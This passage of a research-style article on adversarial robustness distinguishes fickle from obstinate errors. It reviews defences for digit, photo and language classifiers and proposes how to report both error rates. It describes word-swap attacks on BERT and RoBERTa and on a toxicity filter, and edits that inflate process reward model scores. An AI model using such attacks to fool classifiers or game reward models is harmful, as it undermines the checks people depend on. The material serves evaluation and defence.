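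Jacobsen and colleagues describe these failures as excessive invariance, because the networks had learned to ignore the digit. By the definitions used here, the errors caused by removing the pixel are fickle, since the prediction changes while the digit stays the same. Misclassifying a 5 on the background that used to accompany 3s is a fickle error if one starts from a 5 and changes the background, but an obstinate error if one starts from a 3 and changes the digit. The loss therefore seems to reduce some errors of both kinds that come from relying on a single clue. Jacobsen and colleagues did not test it against standard fickle attacks such as PGD, as Rauter and colleagues also point out.

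### Rotating and shifting the digits

Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, *data augmentation*, which adds copies of the training images altered in ways that are certain to preserve their labels. In their artificial task, a classifier could score well by using a feature that had little to do with the true label. Randomizing that feature during training would make it useless, leaving only the feature that determines the label.

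No list of misleading features exists for digits, but a slightly rotated or shifted 5 is still a 5. For each training image, the training method sampled 10 random combinations of rotation and shift, attacked each result with 40 steps of PGD, and trained the classifier on the most damaging one. For budgets of 0.25 or more, training had to start at 0.2 and raise the budget by 0.05 every five epochs.

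This should make obstinate errors harder to learn, because some rotated or shifted 5s will be close to some 3s. With a large budget, the copied labels then require the network to label one image 3 and a nearly identical one 5. As expected, robust accuracy became harder to achieve as the budget grew. At budgets that alter true labels, lower robust accuracy can be a good sign.

The networks trained with augmentation agreed with people more often on digits that had changed within a budget of 0.4, but those trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network. Augmentation only partly undid the harm, even though the training was designed to mirror the attack, which produced these digits by rotating and shifting training images to match the digit under attack.

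### Training on relabelled digits

Rauter and colleagues added obstinate examples to the training data. They generated these with Tramèr and colleagues' automated attack and tested on the hand-made digits from the same study. Their fickle attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

The experiments compared two ways of labelling the obstinate training examples. The "algorithm-defined" label was the label of the starting image, so an 8 redrawn as a 3 kept the label 8. For the "human-defined" label, ten people classified each of 500 images and the most common answer became the label. Some networks were trained on the obstinate examples only after their earlier training had finished. Another network, after ordinary training, was trained on both kinds of example at once, with 1,000 new fickle examples and the same 500 obstinate ones in every round.

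| Training | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on fickle examples | Accuracy on obstinate examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then obstinate with original labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then obstinate with original labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then obstinate with people's labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
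| Adversarial, then obstinate with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once, with people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training with the original labels did enormous damage because it taught the network the errors it was supposed to prevent. Rauter and colleagues describe this as the attack algorithm failing to determine the labels correctly. But the algorithm builds each image from a training image of a different digit, and that digit's label would have been a much better guess. That label would still be wrong whenever the attack failed to change what people see, so human labels are safer.

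With people's labels, training on obstinate examples after adversarial training raised accuracy on obstinate examples by 9 points but lowered it on fickle ones by 37, presumably because the network was no longer trained on fickle examples. Training on both kinds at once gave higher accuracy on both than training in sequence. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised accuracy on obstinate examples by 13 points and lowered it on fickle ones by 10.

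Both adversarial tests used only 100 images, so these differences amount to about 13 and 10 images. The scores also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the jointly trained network reached 87% on fickle examples and 76% on obstinate ones. That would be a much better result, but choosing the best round after seeing the test scores makes a method look better than it is. Someone would need to choose the stopping point using separate images and then repeat the test.

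### Moving antonyms away and synonyms closer

Chen and colleagues proposed *Balanced Adversarial Training* (BAT) for text, which needs no new labels. It trains a language model to form similar internal representations of a sentence and a version with synonyms swapped in, but different ones when the swapped words are antonyms. Like SAFER, BAT swaps words at random instead of searching for swaps that fool the model.

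Suppose *x* is the original sentence, *x*f is a version with synonyms and *x*o is a version with an antonym. The distance between two internal codes is *d*. The pairwise version of the method minimizes

*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) + α *d*(*x*, *x*f) + β max(0, *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*o))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original sentence, though the paper leaves out its minus sign. The second grows as the synonym version moves away from the original, which discourages fickle errors. The third penalizes an antonym version that is within the margin *m* of the original, which discourages obstinate errors. The weights α and β set the importance of each.

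The triplet version combines the two distances in one term, with a single weight λ:

*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) + λ max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*f) + *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*o))

This term is zero only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least *m*. Suppose the synonym version is 0.3 from the original and the antonym version is 0.4 from it. With *m* = 1, the expression inside the maximum is 0.3 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.9, so training still pushes strongly to separate them.

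Chen and colleagues use a distance based on cosine similarity, with a range from 0 to 1, and found that a margin of 1 worked best. At that margin, the quantities inside both maximums can never be negative. The triplet loss is then identical to the pairwise loss with α and β both equal to λ. If both versions used a margin of 1, any difference between their results must come from the weights or other training settings, or from chance. The triplet version usually did better, and these are its attack success rates:

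| Task and model | Synonyms: ordinary training | Synonyms: SAFER | Synonyms: BAT | Antonyms: ordinary training | Antonyms: SAFER | Antonyms: BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 36.6% | 10.6% | 25.7% | 57.5% | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 67.2% | 33.0% |
| QQP, BERT | 21.2% | 4.8% | 15.7% | 44.9% | 50.1% | 16.2% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% | 13.0% |
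| SNLI, BERT | 27.5% | 4.2% | 15.5% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 44.2% |
| MRPC, BERT | 8.2% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 67.8% | 77.2% | 45.2% |

BAT lowered both attack success rates in all six cases and kept ordinary accuracy within 1 percentage point of standard training. This is the best evidence that one training method can reduce both errors. However, its protection against synonyms is modest, at only 2 points for RoBERTa on QQP, and SAFER gives much more. A2T is closer to BAT. For BERT on QQP, BAT did 1 point worse than A2T against synonyms and 20 points better against antonyms.

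Changing the weights in the pairwise version reduces one error but increases the other. For BERT on MNLI, raising α made antonym attacks more successful, and raising β made synonym attacks slightly more successful. In the triplet version, raising λ lowered ordinary accuracy.

BAT gives the antonym version no label, so the model learns that the meaning has changed but not what the new answer is. MNLI has three labels, so if an antonym turns an entailment into a contradiction and the model answers "neutral", the obstinate attack has failed but the answer is still wrong. The antonym success rate doesn't count such errors, so its fall from 57.5% to 34.3% doesn't mean the model answers that many more altered pairs correctly.

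Some antonym edits don't change the correct label, but BAT trains the model to respond to those too. If the model changes its prediction after such an edit, it has made a fickle error, but the antonym test counts this as a success for the defence. Nobody has checked by hand how much of the improvement comes from these cases.

### Using the network's prediction as the true label

Photographs have no equivalent of a list of antonyms. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to train networks for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget. With changes this large, some attacked images look unchanged and others look partly like another class. Requiring the original label for all of them lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which fell from 81.1% to 64.9% when standard PGD training used 16/255 instead of 8/255.

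*Oracle-aligned adversarial training* gradually raises the limit on perturbation size. It trains in the usual way up to 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of attacked image above that.

For images that should keep their label, the attack is designed to increase the classification loss while keeping the altered image perceptually close to the original. It measures closeness with LPIPS, which compares the internal codes that a network assigns to two images. Addepalli and colleagues found that an ordinary network's codes didn't separate harmless changes from harmful ones, so they took the codes from an averaged copy of the robust network they were training. The network being trained learns to give the altered images the same prediction as the originals.

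For images that may have changed class, they first make a stronger attack with a budget of at least 16/255, then scale it back to the current budget. The training target for the scaled-back image *x′* is a mixture of two predictions:

target = α *f*(*x*) + (1 − α) *f*(*x″*)

In this formula, *f* gives a probability for each class and *x″* is the strongly attacked image. Suppose the network assigns a photograph of a frog probabilities of 90% for "frog" and 10% for "deer", and assigns the strongly attacked version 20% and 80%. With α = 0.8, the target for the image in between is 76% "frog" and 24% "deer". The network may become less certain as the frog begins to look like a deer, but in this example it must still give "frog" the higher probability.

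Addepalli and colleagues use the network's own prediction in place of human judgment about whether the attacked image looks like a deer, because strong attacks on robust networks tend to produce visible features of the new class. This is reasonable when the network's prediction changes at about the same point as people's judgment. But the training target reinforces the network's error if the network is obstinate and still classifies *x″* as a frog after people see a deer, or if it is fickle and classifies the image as a deer before people do.

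With WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, the method kept ordinary accuracy at 85.3% and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 56.2% to 58.0%, compared with AWP, the leading earlier method that used no extra training data. At 16/255, robust accuracy rose from 30.9% to 35.3% under two attacks that don't use gradients. Addepalli and colleagues chose those attacks because they usually leave the image recognizable, so it is fairer to judge the classifier against the original labels.

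Addepalli and colleagues also trained a smaller network without the mixed targets and LPIPS. Compared with the full method, this lowered ordinary accuracy from 80.2% to 77.2% but raised robust accuracy at 16/255 under a gradient attack from 22.7% to 24.9%. Some of that extra robustness may consist of obstinate errors, since gradient attacks on robust networks are the ones that can change what an image shows. Or it may be real protection that the full method loses. Human labels for the attacked images would show which, but the study has none. It lists agreement with people on changed images as an ideal goal but doesn't measure it because the labels are difficult to obtain.

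### A different budget for each image

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) give each training image its own perturbation budget instead of softening the labels. In their CIFAR-10 examples, a change of 8/255 can make a bird look something like a deer, while an image of a deer stays recognizable after much larger changes. The same budget can therefore be too large for the bird and smaller than necessary for the deer.

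They start with the usual budget of 8/255 for all images. After 5 or 10 epochs, they begin to adjust each image's budget:

1. Attack the image with a budget 1.9/255 larger than its current one. If the network still gives the original label, aim for the larger budget.
2. Otherwise, attack it with the current budget. If the network withstands this, aim to keep it.
3. Otherwise, aim for a budget 1.9/255 smaller.
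4. Move a tenth of the way towards the chosen budget.

When an image with a perturbation budget of 8/255 withstands an attack of 9.9/255, its budget rises to 8.19/255. The network trains on unperturbed versions of images it already misclassifies.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 83.2% to 87.3%, while robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary images was 62.7%, compared with 51.0% for training at a fixed 16/255. Robust accuracy rose from 49.1% to 54.6% at 8/255 but fell from 35.8% to 22.7% at 16/255.

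Ideally, each budget would stop where the true label changes. Balaji and colleagues instead use the point where the network's prediction changes, which creates the same circularity as the mixed targets. Suppose the true label of the bird image changes to "deer" at 6/255. If the network is already insensitive to changes of that size, attacks at 8 or 10/255 fail, the budget grows, and the network trains on more deer labeled "bird". If the network's prediction changes at 3/255, the budget shrinks, and training gives the network less protection on an image where it is already too sensitive.

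The example images are encouraging, because those with small budgets often look ambiguous and visibly change class at 8/255 or more, while those with large budgets keep their class at 16/255. But these are selected examples, without a count or a human study. The average budget also rose to about 11/255, so the method trains on larger changes than usual for many images. The method could therefore make a network less obstinate around ambiguous images and more obstinate elsewhere. Chowdhury and Urner's proposal avoids the circularity by measuring the distance to the nearest training image with another label.

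Other methods also vary the budget. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two that choose a budget for each input, *Max-Margin Adversarial training* and *Customized Adversarial Training*. The second also adjusts the certainty of the training label based on the size of the change, which resembles Addepalli and colleagues' mixed targets. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) sets a budget for each class, for datasets where some classes are much rarer than others.

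### Recent successors

Researchers still disagree about how to treat images near the classifier's boundary. Some methods give them extra weight, while others reduce their weight or their perturbations. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested reducing the perturbations on CIFAR-10. They reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or zero for correctly classified images that an attack of less than 0.8/255 could fool. Robust accuracy barely changed, and the 0.8/255 perturbation improved ordinary accuracy. Reducing the perturbation for the other images severely reduced robustness.

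The boundary here is the network's, so images near it aren't necessarily ambiguous. An image within 0.8/255 of the boundary usually isn't about to change its true label, because a change that small is invisible. In most cases the network is fickle there, so the result doesn't support smaller budgets around ambiguous images. It suggests that large perturbations of images near the network's boundary are wasted effort, but not that removing them prevents obstinate errors.

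Their full method also encourages the network's internal code to change steadily with the input while the prediction stays the same, so half of a perturbation should move the code half as far as the whole perturbation does. To approximate this, they attack two altered copies of an image, such as different crops. They then train the network so that its prediction for a blend of the attacked copies matches the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) proposes a similar goal, in which the internal response grows in proportion to the perturbation as long as the prediction doesn't change.

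This might prevent different images from sharing an internal code, but it doesn't directly prevent obstinate decisions. The code of a redrawn digit can change while the prediction stays the same, and both methods train the classifier to do this within the budget. They target the tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and fickle robustness, so any benefit against obstinate errors would be a side effect.

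### Attacks unlike those in training

A defence that works only against the attack used in training may have overfitted to that attack. There is some evidence that defences against fickle errors can generalise further. Addepalli and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞ changes, but their CIFAR-10 network also beat AWP by 6 points on ℓ2 changes of size 1, 8 points on ℓ1 changes of size 5, and 5 points when the attacker could alter seven pixels. The gain was only 1 point on common corruptions such as blur and noise.

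Balaji and colleagues' adaptive budgets raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 73.7% with a fixed budget to 78.8%, compared with 72.7% for ordinary training. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, their ResNet-50 was more accurate than one trained with a fixed budget but less accurate than one with ordinary training.

The evidence for obstinate errors is more limited. Rauter and colleagues trained on automated examples and tested on hand-made ones, so the test attack differed from the training attack. The training helped the adversarially trained network but not the ordinary one, and neither scored above the 80.0% of a network trained without any adversarial examples. Training on obstinate examples seems to have undone some of the damage from adversarial training without making the network better at recognizing redrawn digits in general. There were only 500 obstinate examples, which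 may be too few to expect more.

Chen and colleagues trained and tested BAT with antonyms from the same source, WordNet. The test replaces important words instead of random ones, but a model could still do well by learning to react to particular pairs of words. On MNLI's second validation set, which contains kinds of text absent from the training data, antonym attacks on BERT succeeded 34.6% of the time after BAT, compared with 58.6% after ordinary training. This result shows that BAT also helps on new sentences, but the attack is still the same. Chen and colleagues report results for the negation attack only for models trained with SAFER.

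The most promising result comes from Welbl and colleagues, who found that training on questions with replaced names also helped against distracting sentences, a quite different kind of attack. A similar test of BAT, using the negation attack, would take little work because it needs no new training data. It would show whether the model has learned to detect reversed meanings or only antonyms.

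## How the distinction changes the measurement of robustness

Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT) makes a language model less vulnerable to antonym attacks than SAFER does, but more vulnerable to synonym attacks. So which model is more robust depends on how much each kind of error matters. Robust accuracy, the usual score, doesn't count obstinate errors.

### What robust accuracy leaves out

A classifier with 70% robust accuracy may have correctly changed its prediction on some of the other 30% of inputs, and may have made obstinate errors on some of the 70%.

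The possible size of the discrepancy depends on how often labels change. Let *R* be robust accuracy, and let *T* be the share of inputs for which the classifier makes no error anywhere within the budget, which is 1 minus the error-region risk of Diochnos and colleagues. Let *a* be the share of inputs for which some allowed change gives the input a different true label or makes it unrecognizable. The two scores can disagree only on those inputs, so

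|*T* − *R*| ≤ *a*

If *R* is 70% and *a* is 5%, *T* is between 65% and 75%. If *a* is 0, *R* and *T* are equal. But *a* is hard to measure, because an attack that tries to change people's labels may miss some changes to the input that would work.

### How current rules treat label changes

RobustBench uses fixed budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues took these budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label "should stay the same", but the evaluation doesn't check whether it does.

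The rules are much stricter about weak attacks. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The last one doesn't use gradients, so it should rarely succeed where the others failed. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, the software warns that the result may be unreliable. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5% and gave the warning. Repeating the last attack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.4%.

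RobustBench also excludes classifiers that round their inputs, because rounding leaves gradient attacks without a useful gradient. Rounding is also one known cause of obstinate errors, though that is not why RobustBench excludes it.

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still described RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. *VanillaBench* adds the ordinary accuracy of undefended networks, which helps show how much of that accuracy a defence loses. Neither benchmark measures obstinate errors.

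An earlier checklist comes closer to addressing label changes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) tell researchers to justify their perturbation budgets and warn that skipping this step can invalidate a result. They also recommend increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every input, and plotting accuracy at each budget. At the largest budgets, an attack may succeed by turning the input into a real member of another class. The classifier is then right to change its prediction, but the plot counts this as a successful attack.

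This makes sense for their purpose, which is to catch faulty attacks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a paper reports a higher score, its attack isn't working. But this check detects only impossible scores, and a classifier can make many obstinate errors at budgets well below 0.5.

### Weighting the two errors

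To compare models on both errors, let *w* be the share of attacks that are obstinate. If fickle attacks succeed at a rate *F* and obstinate ones at a rate *O*, the average success rate is

(1 − *w*)*F* + *wO*

For BERT on MNLI, the synonym and antonym results of Chen and colleagues give these averages, in percent, for SAFER and the triplet version of BAT:

- SAFER: 10.61(1 − *w*) + 63.33*w* = 10.61 + 52.72*w*
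- BAT: 25.70(1 − *w*) + 34.25*w* = 25.70 + 8.55*w*

The two are equal when 44.17*w* = 15.09, so *w* is about 34%. SAFER has the lower average below that point, and BAT has the lower average above it. If half the attacks are obstinate, the averages are 37.0% for SAFER and 30.0% for BAT. The same calculation gives lower crossover points for most of the other tasks:

| Task and model | BAT has the lower average when *w* exceeds |
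|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 34% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 34% |
| QQP, BERT | 24% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 27% |
| SNLI, BERT | 29% |
| MRPC, BERT | 10% |

A2T, the ordinary adversarial training method, never has the lowest average for BERT on MNLI, although it resists synonyms better than BAT and antonyms better than SAFER. At *w* = 34%, where BAT and SAFER tie at 28.6%, A2T's average is 33.6%.

Errors in the word lists could move these crossover points. Suppose 30% of the gap between SAFER and BAT on antonyms came from edits that didn't change the correct answer. Removing that part would raise the crossover for BERT on MNLI from 34% to 43%. If instead 30% of the gap on synonyms came from edits that did change the answer, removing that part would lower the crossover from 34% to 27%.

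The two success rates also come from different inputs. The antonym attack skips neutral pairs in MNLI and non-duplicates in QQP, and Chen and colleagues describe no such limit for the synonym attack. On MNLI, *w* is therefore the share of attacks that use antonyms on entailments and contradictions, a narrower category than obstinate attacks in general. Each rate covers only inputs that the tested model classified correctly.

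An average may be the wrong measure if the attacker can try both attacks on every input. Suppose the rates for BERT on MNLI applied to the same sentence pairs. The antonym attack alone would succeed against SAFER on 63.3% of pairs, so at least one attack would succeed on at least that many. Against BAT, at least one attack would succeed on at most 60.0% of pairs, the sum of the two rates. BAT would therefore do better however much the successes overlap, and the same is true of the other five rows in the table. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results for each input so that readers can see on how many inputs every attack fails.

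Rauter and colleagues made the weighted comparison themselves for handwritten digits, using accuracy instead of attack success:

- Ordinary training: 80.0*w*
- Adversarial training: 88.9 − 31.0*w*
- Joint training on both kinds of example: 79.0 − 8.0*w*

As *w* increases, joint training overtakes adversarial training at 43% and falls behind ordinary training at 90%. Its lead between those points is often small. At *w* = 50%, it averages 75.0%, compared with 73.4% for adversarial training. Its largest lead is 8.5 points, at *w* = 80%. Each accuracy comes from a separate set of 100 images. If the jointly trained network made three more mistakes on either set, the lower crossover would move from 43% to about 50%.

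The two digit tests also differ in strength, because the fickle attack adapts to each network while the obstinate images are the same for all of them.

Most systems also receive many inputs that nobody has attacked. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a comparison in which one defence was worth using only if attackers appeared at least 7.1% of the time. Rauter and colleagues' figures allow a similar calculation. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 96.2%. If all attacks are fickle, adversarial training raises overall accuracy once attacks make up 4% of inputs, and this threshold rises to 10% if half the attacks are obstinate. If more than 80% are obstinate, it lowers overall accuracy however common attacks are.

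### Whether attackers want obstinate examples

One objection is that real attackers want only fickle examples. A spammer's message must still advertise, and malware must still work. Nobody gains by turning malware into a harmless program that a virus scanner still blocks. Carlini and colleagues note that people defending against malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

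But either type of attack can produce that kind of error. Suppose a moderation filter correctly allows the comment "Nobody should hurt him". A troll changes "Nobody" to "Somebody", and the filter still allows it, so the new comment is an obstinate example. Now suppose the troll starts with "Somebody should beat him up", which the filter blocks, and rewords it as "Somebody should hurt him". This is the same comment as before, but now it is a fickle example.

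The troll doesn't care whether an adversarial example is fickle or obstinate, but a tester should. If the tester starts only from blocked comments and changes one word at a time, the search can't get from "beat him up" to "hurt him". A search that started from the harmless comment would find the error in one step. This weakness in classifiers can be severe. Chen and colleagues found that adding toxic words to comments fooled a toxicity classifier almost every time.

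Gilmer and colleagues list five degrees of freedom an attacker might have:

- The attacker receives an input and must make changes that nobody can detect.
- The attacker receives an input and may change anything except its content, such as who appears in a photograph.
- The attacker may submit any input that looks genuine.
- The attacker may submit any input with a certain kind of content, such as a working virus or an advertisement.
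- The attacker may submit anything.

Only the first two kinds of attack start from a fixed input. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where attackers would need to make undetectable changes and found no convincing example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. A troll who wants to post something objectionable can choose any image that gets through. Spammers sometimes create an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with, and the result is neither fickle nor obstinate.

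Attackers usually want errors in one direction, as the objection says. Obstinate tests are still relevant, but this preference makes *w* hard to interpret, because for many attacks *w* reflects where the tester chose to start rather than what attackers want. It is safer to report the range of *w* over which each model does better than to rank the models at a single value.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than receiving one piece of spam. A developer can account for this by weighting each error rate by the harm that error does before averaging. In a moderation filter, obstinate errors that let harmful comments through may do much more or less harm than those that block harmless ones, and a single obstinate rate would hide that difference.

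### Why keep a small fixed budget

Small fixed budgets are still a good test for fickle errors, because the label copied from the original input is nearly always right when ε is small enough. A precise budget also lets researchers disprove claims about a defence. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that were weaker than their inventors had reported. Finding those mistakes would have been much harder if each paper had used its own idea of a reasonable change.

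Carlini and colleagues add that a classifier that fails on small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. The CIFAR-10 results show that fickle errors at small budgets are far from solved. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on images from other sources, so progress on the benchmark may have wider benefits.

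There is less evidence that these benefits extend to other attacks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences were trained directly against the benchmark's own attack and didn't seem to generalise to other kinds of attack.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on an MNIST network that strongly resisted ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. They altered only background pixels, leaving everything within two pixels of a bright stroke untouched. The images still showed the same digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and typically needed six attempts to find an error.

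It makes more sense to keep ε small and test large harmless edits separately than to raise ε, because a ball big enough to include the background changes would also include images of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues suggest defining families of such edits and leaving some out of training, to see whether a defence works on edits it wasn't trained on.

### Choosing budgets and checking labels

The perturbation budget in a test for fickle examples should be smaller than ε\*(*x*), the distance from *x* to the nearest input with a different true label. Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. Distances within a dataset are only upper limits on ε\*(*x*), so researchers also need to try altering images to change their true labels and ask people what they see.

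If people examine 300 images that an attack has altered within a proposed budget, and none has a new label, we can be 95% confident that the attack changes the label of no more than about 1% of images. A better attack might change more, so reports should describe the attack alongside this figure, as they do for robust accuracy.

People should also label a sample of the images on which the fickle attack failed, since any obstinate errors will be among those. Including some unaltered images shows how often people disagree with the dataset's labels even without an attack, and a "none of these" option keeps unrecognizable images from receiving arbitrary labels.

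*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of label checking. It tests process reward models, which score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning and help train language models. The tests add redundant steps, reorder steps, or insert confident words such as "clearly", none of which should affect whether a solution is correct. If the score rises after such an edit, the model has made something like a fickle error, except that its output is a score instead of a class.

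Three graduate researchers examined 500 edited chains without knowing which edit each one had received or how the models had scored it. Their agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They judged 3.6% of the chains with added steps, 11.3% of the reordered chains and 1.1% of the chains with confident words to be invalid. An automatic rule was supposed to prevent reordering from breaking the logic, but the researchers found cases it had missed.

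Shihab and colleagues say they removed the invalid chains, keeping 4,687 of 5,000. But if 11.3% of all reordered chains were invalid, that would be about 565 chains, and they removed only 313 in total. Some invalid chains probably remained, which is unsurprising because people had checked only a sample. The remaining errors are too few to explain the main result for reordering, which raised the score of one model, Math-Shepherd, by more than 10% on 32.8% of chains.

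The study's data could also be used for an obstinate test. To create incorrect solutions, the researchers had a language model insert a mistake into the middle of correct ones. They used these to calculate the correlation between scores and correctness, which was only 0.38 for Math-Shepherd before any of the three edits. Counting how often the score did not fall after a mistake was inserted would give an obstinate error rate to compare with the fickle one.

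### Reporting both rates

Rauter and colleagues call for future papers on defences to report robustness against obstinate examples too. The most useful report would run both attacks on the same starting inputs and give five figures:

- accuracy on the unaltered inputs
- the success rate of the fickle attack
- the success rate of the obstinate attack
- the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeds
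- how often people agreed with the label assigned to each kind of altered input

Both success rates should count only inputs whose labels people have confirmed. The report should say how many people judged each input and how many of them had to agree. An undefended version of the same network should go through the same tests.

Researchers could also add people's answers to the plot of accuracy against budget that Carlini and colleagues recommend. For each budget, a second line would show how often people still give the original label after an attack designed to change their answer. Wherever the classifier's robust accuracy is above that line, the classifier keeps the original label on more inputs than people do, so it must be making obstinate errors on some of the tested inputs.

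The labelling is feasible on a small scale. A test with 100 starting images, two attacks and ten judges per altered image would require 2,000 human judgments, about as many as Tramèr and colleagues collected for their altered digits. They also published their images and labels, which let Rauter and colleagues test new training methods without repeating the human study. A published set becomes less useful as developers tune their classifiers to it, so benchmark organizers would need to keep some labelled images private or periodically produce new ones.
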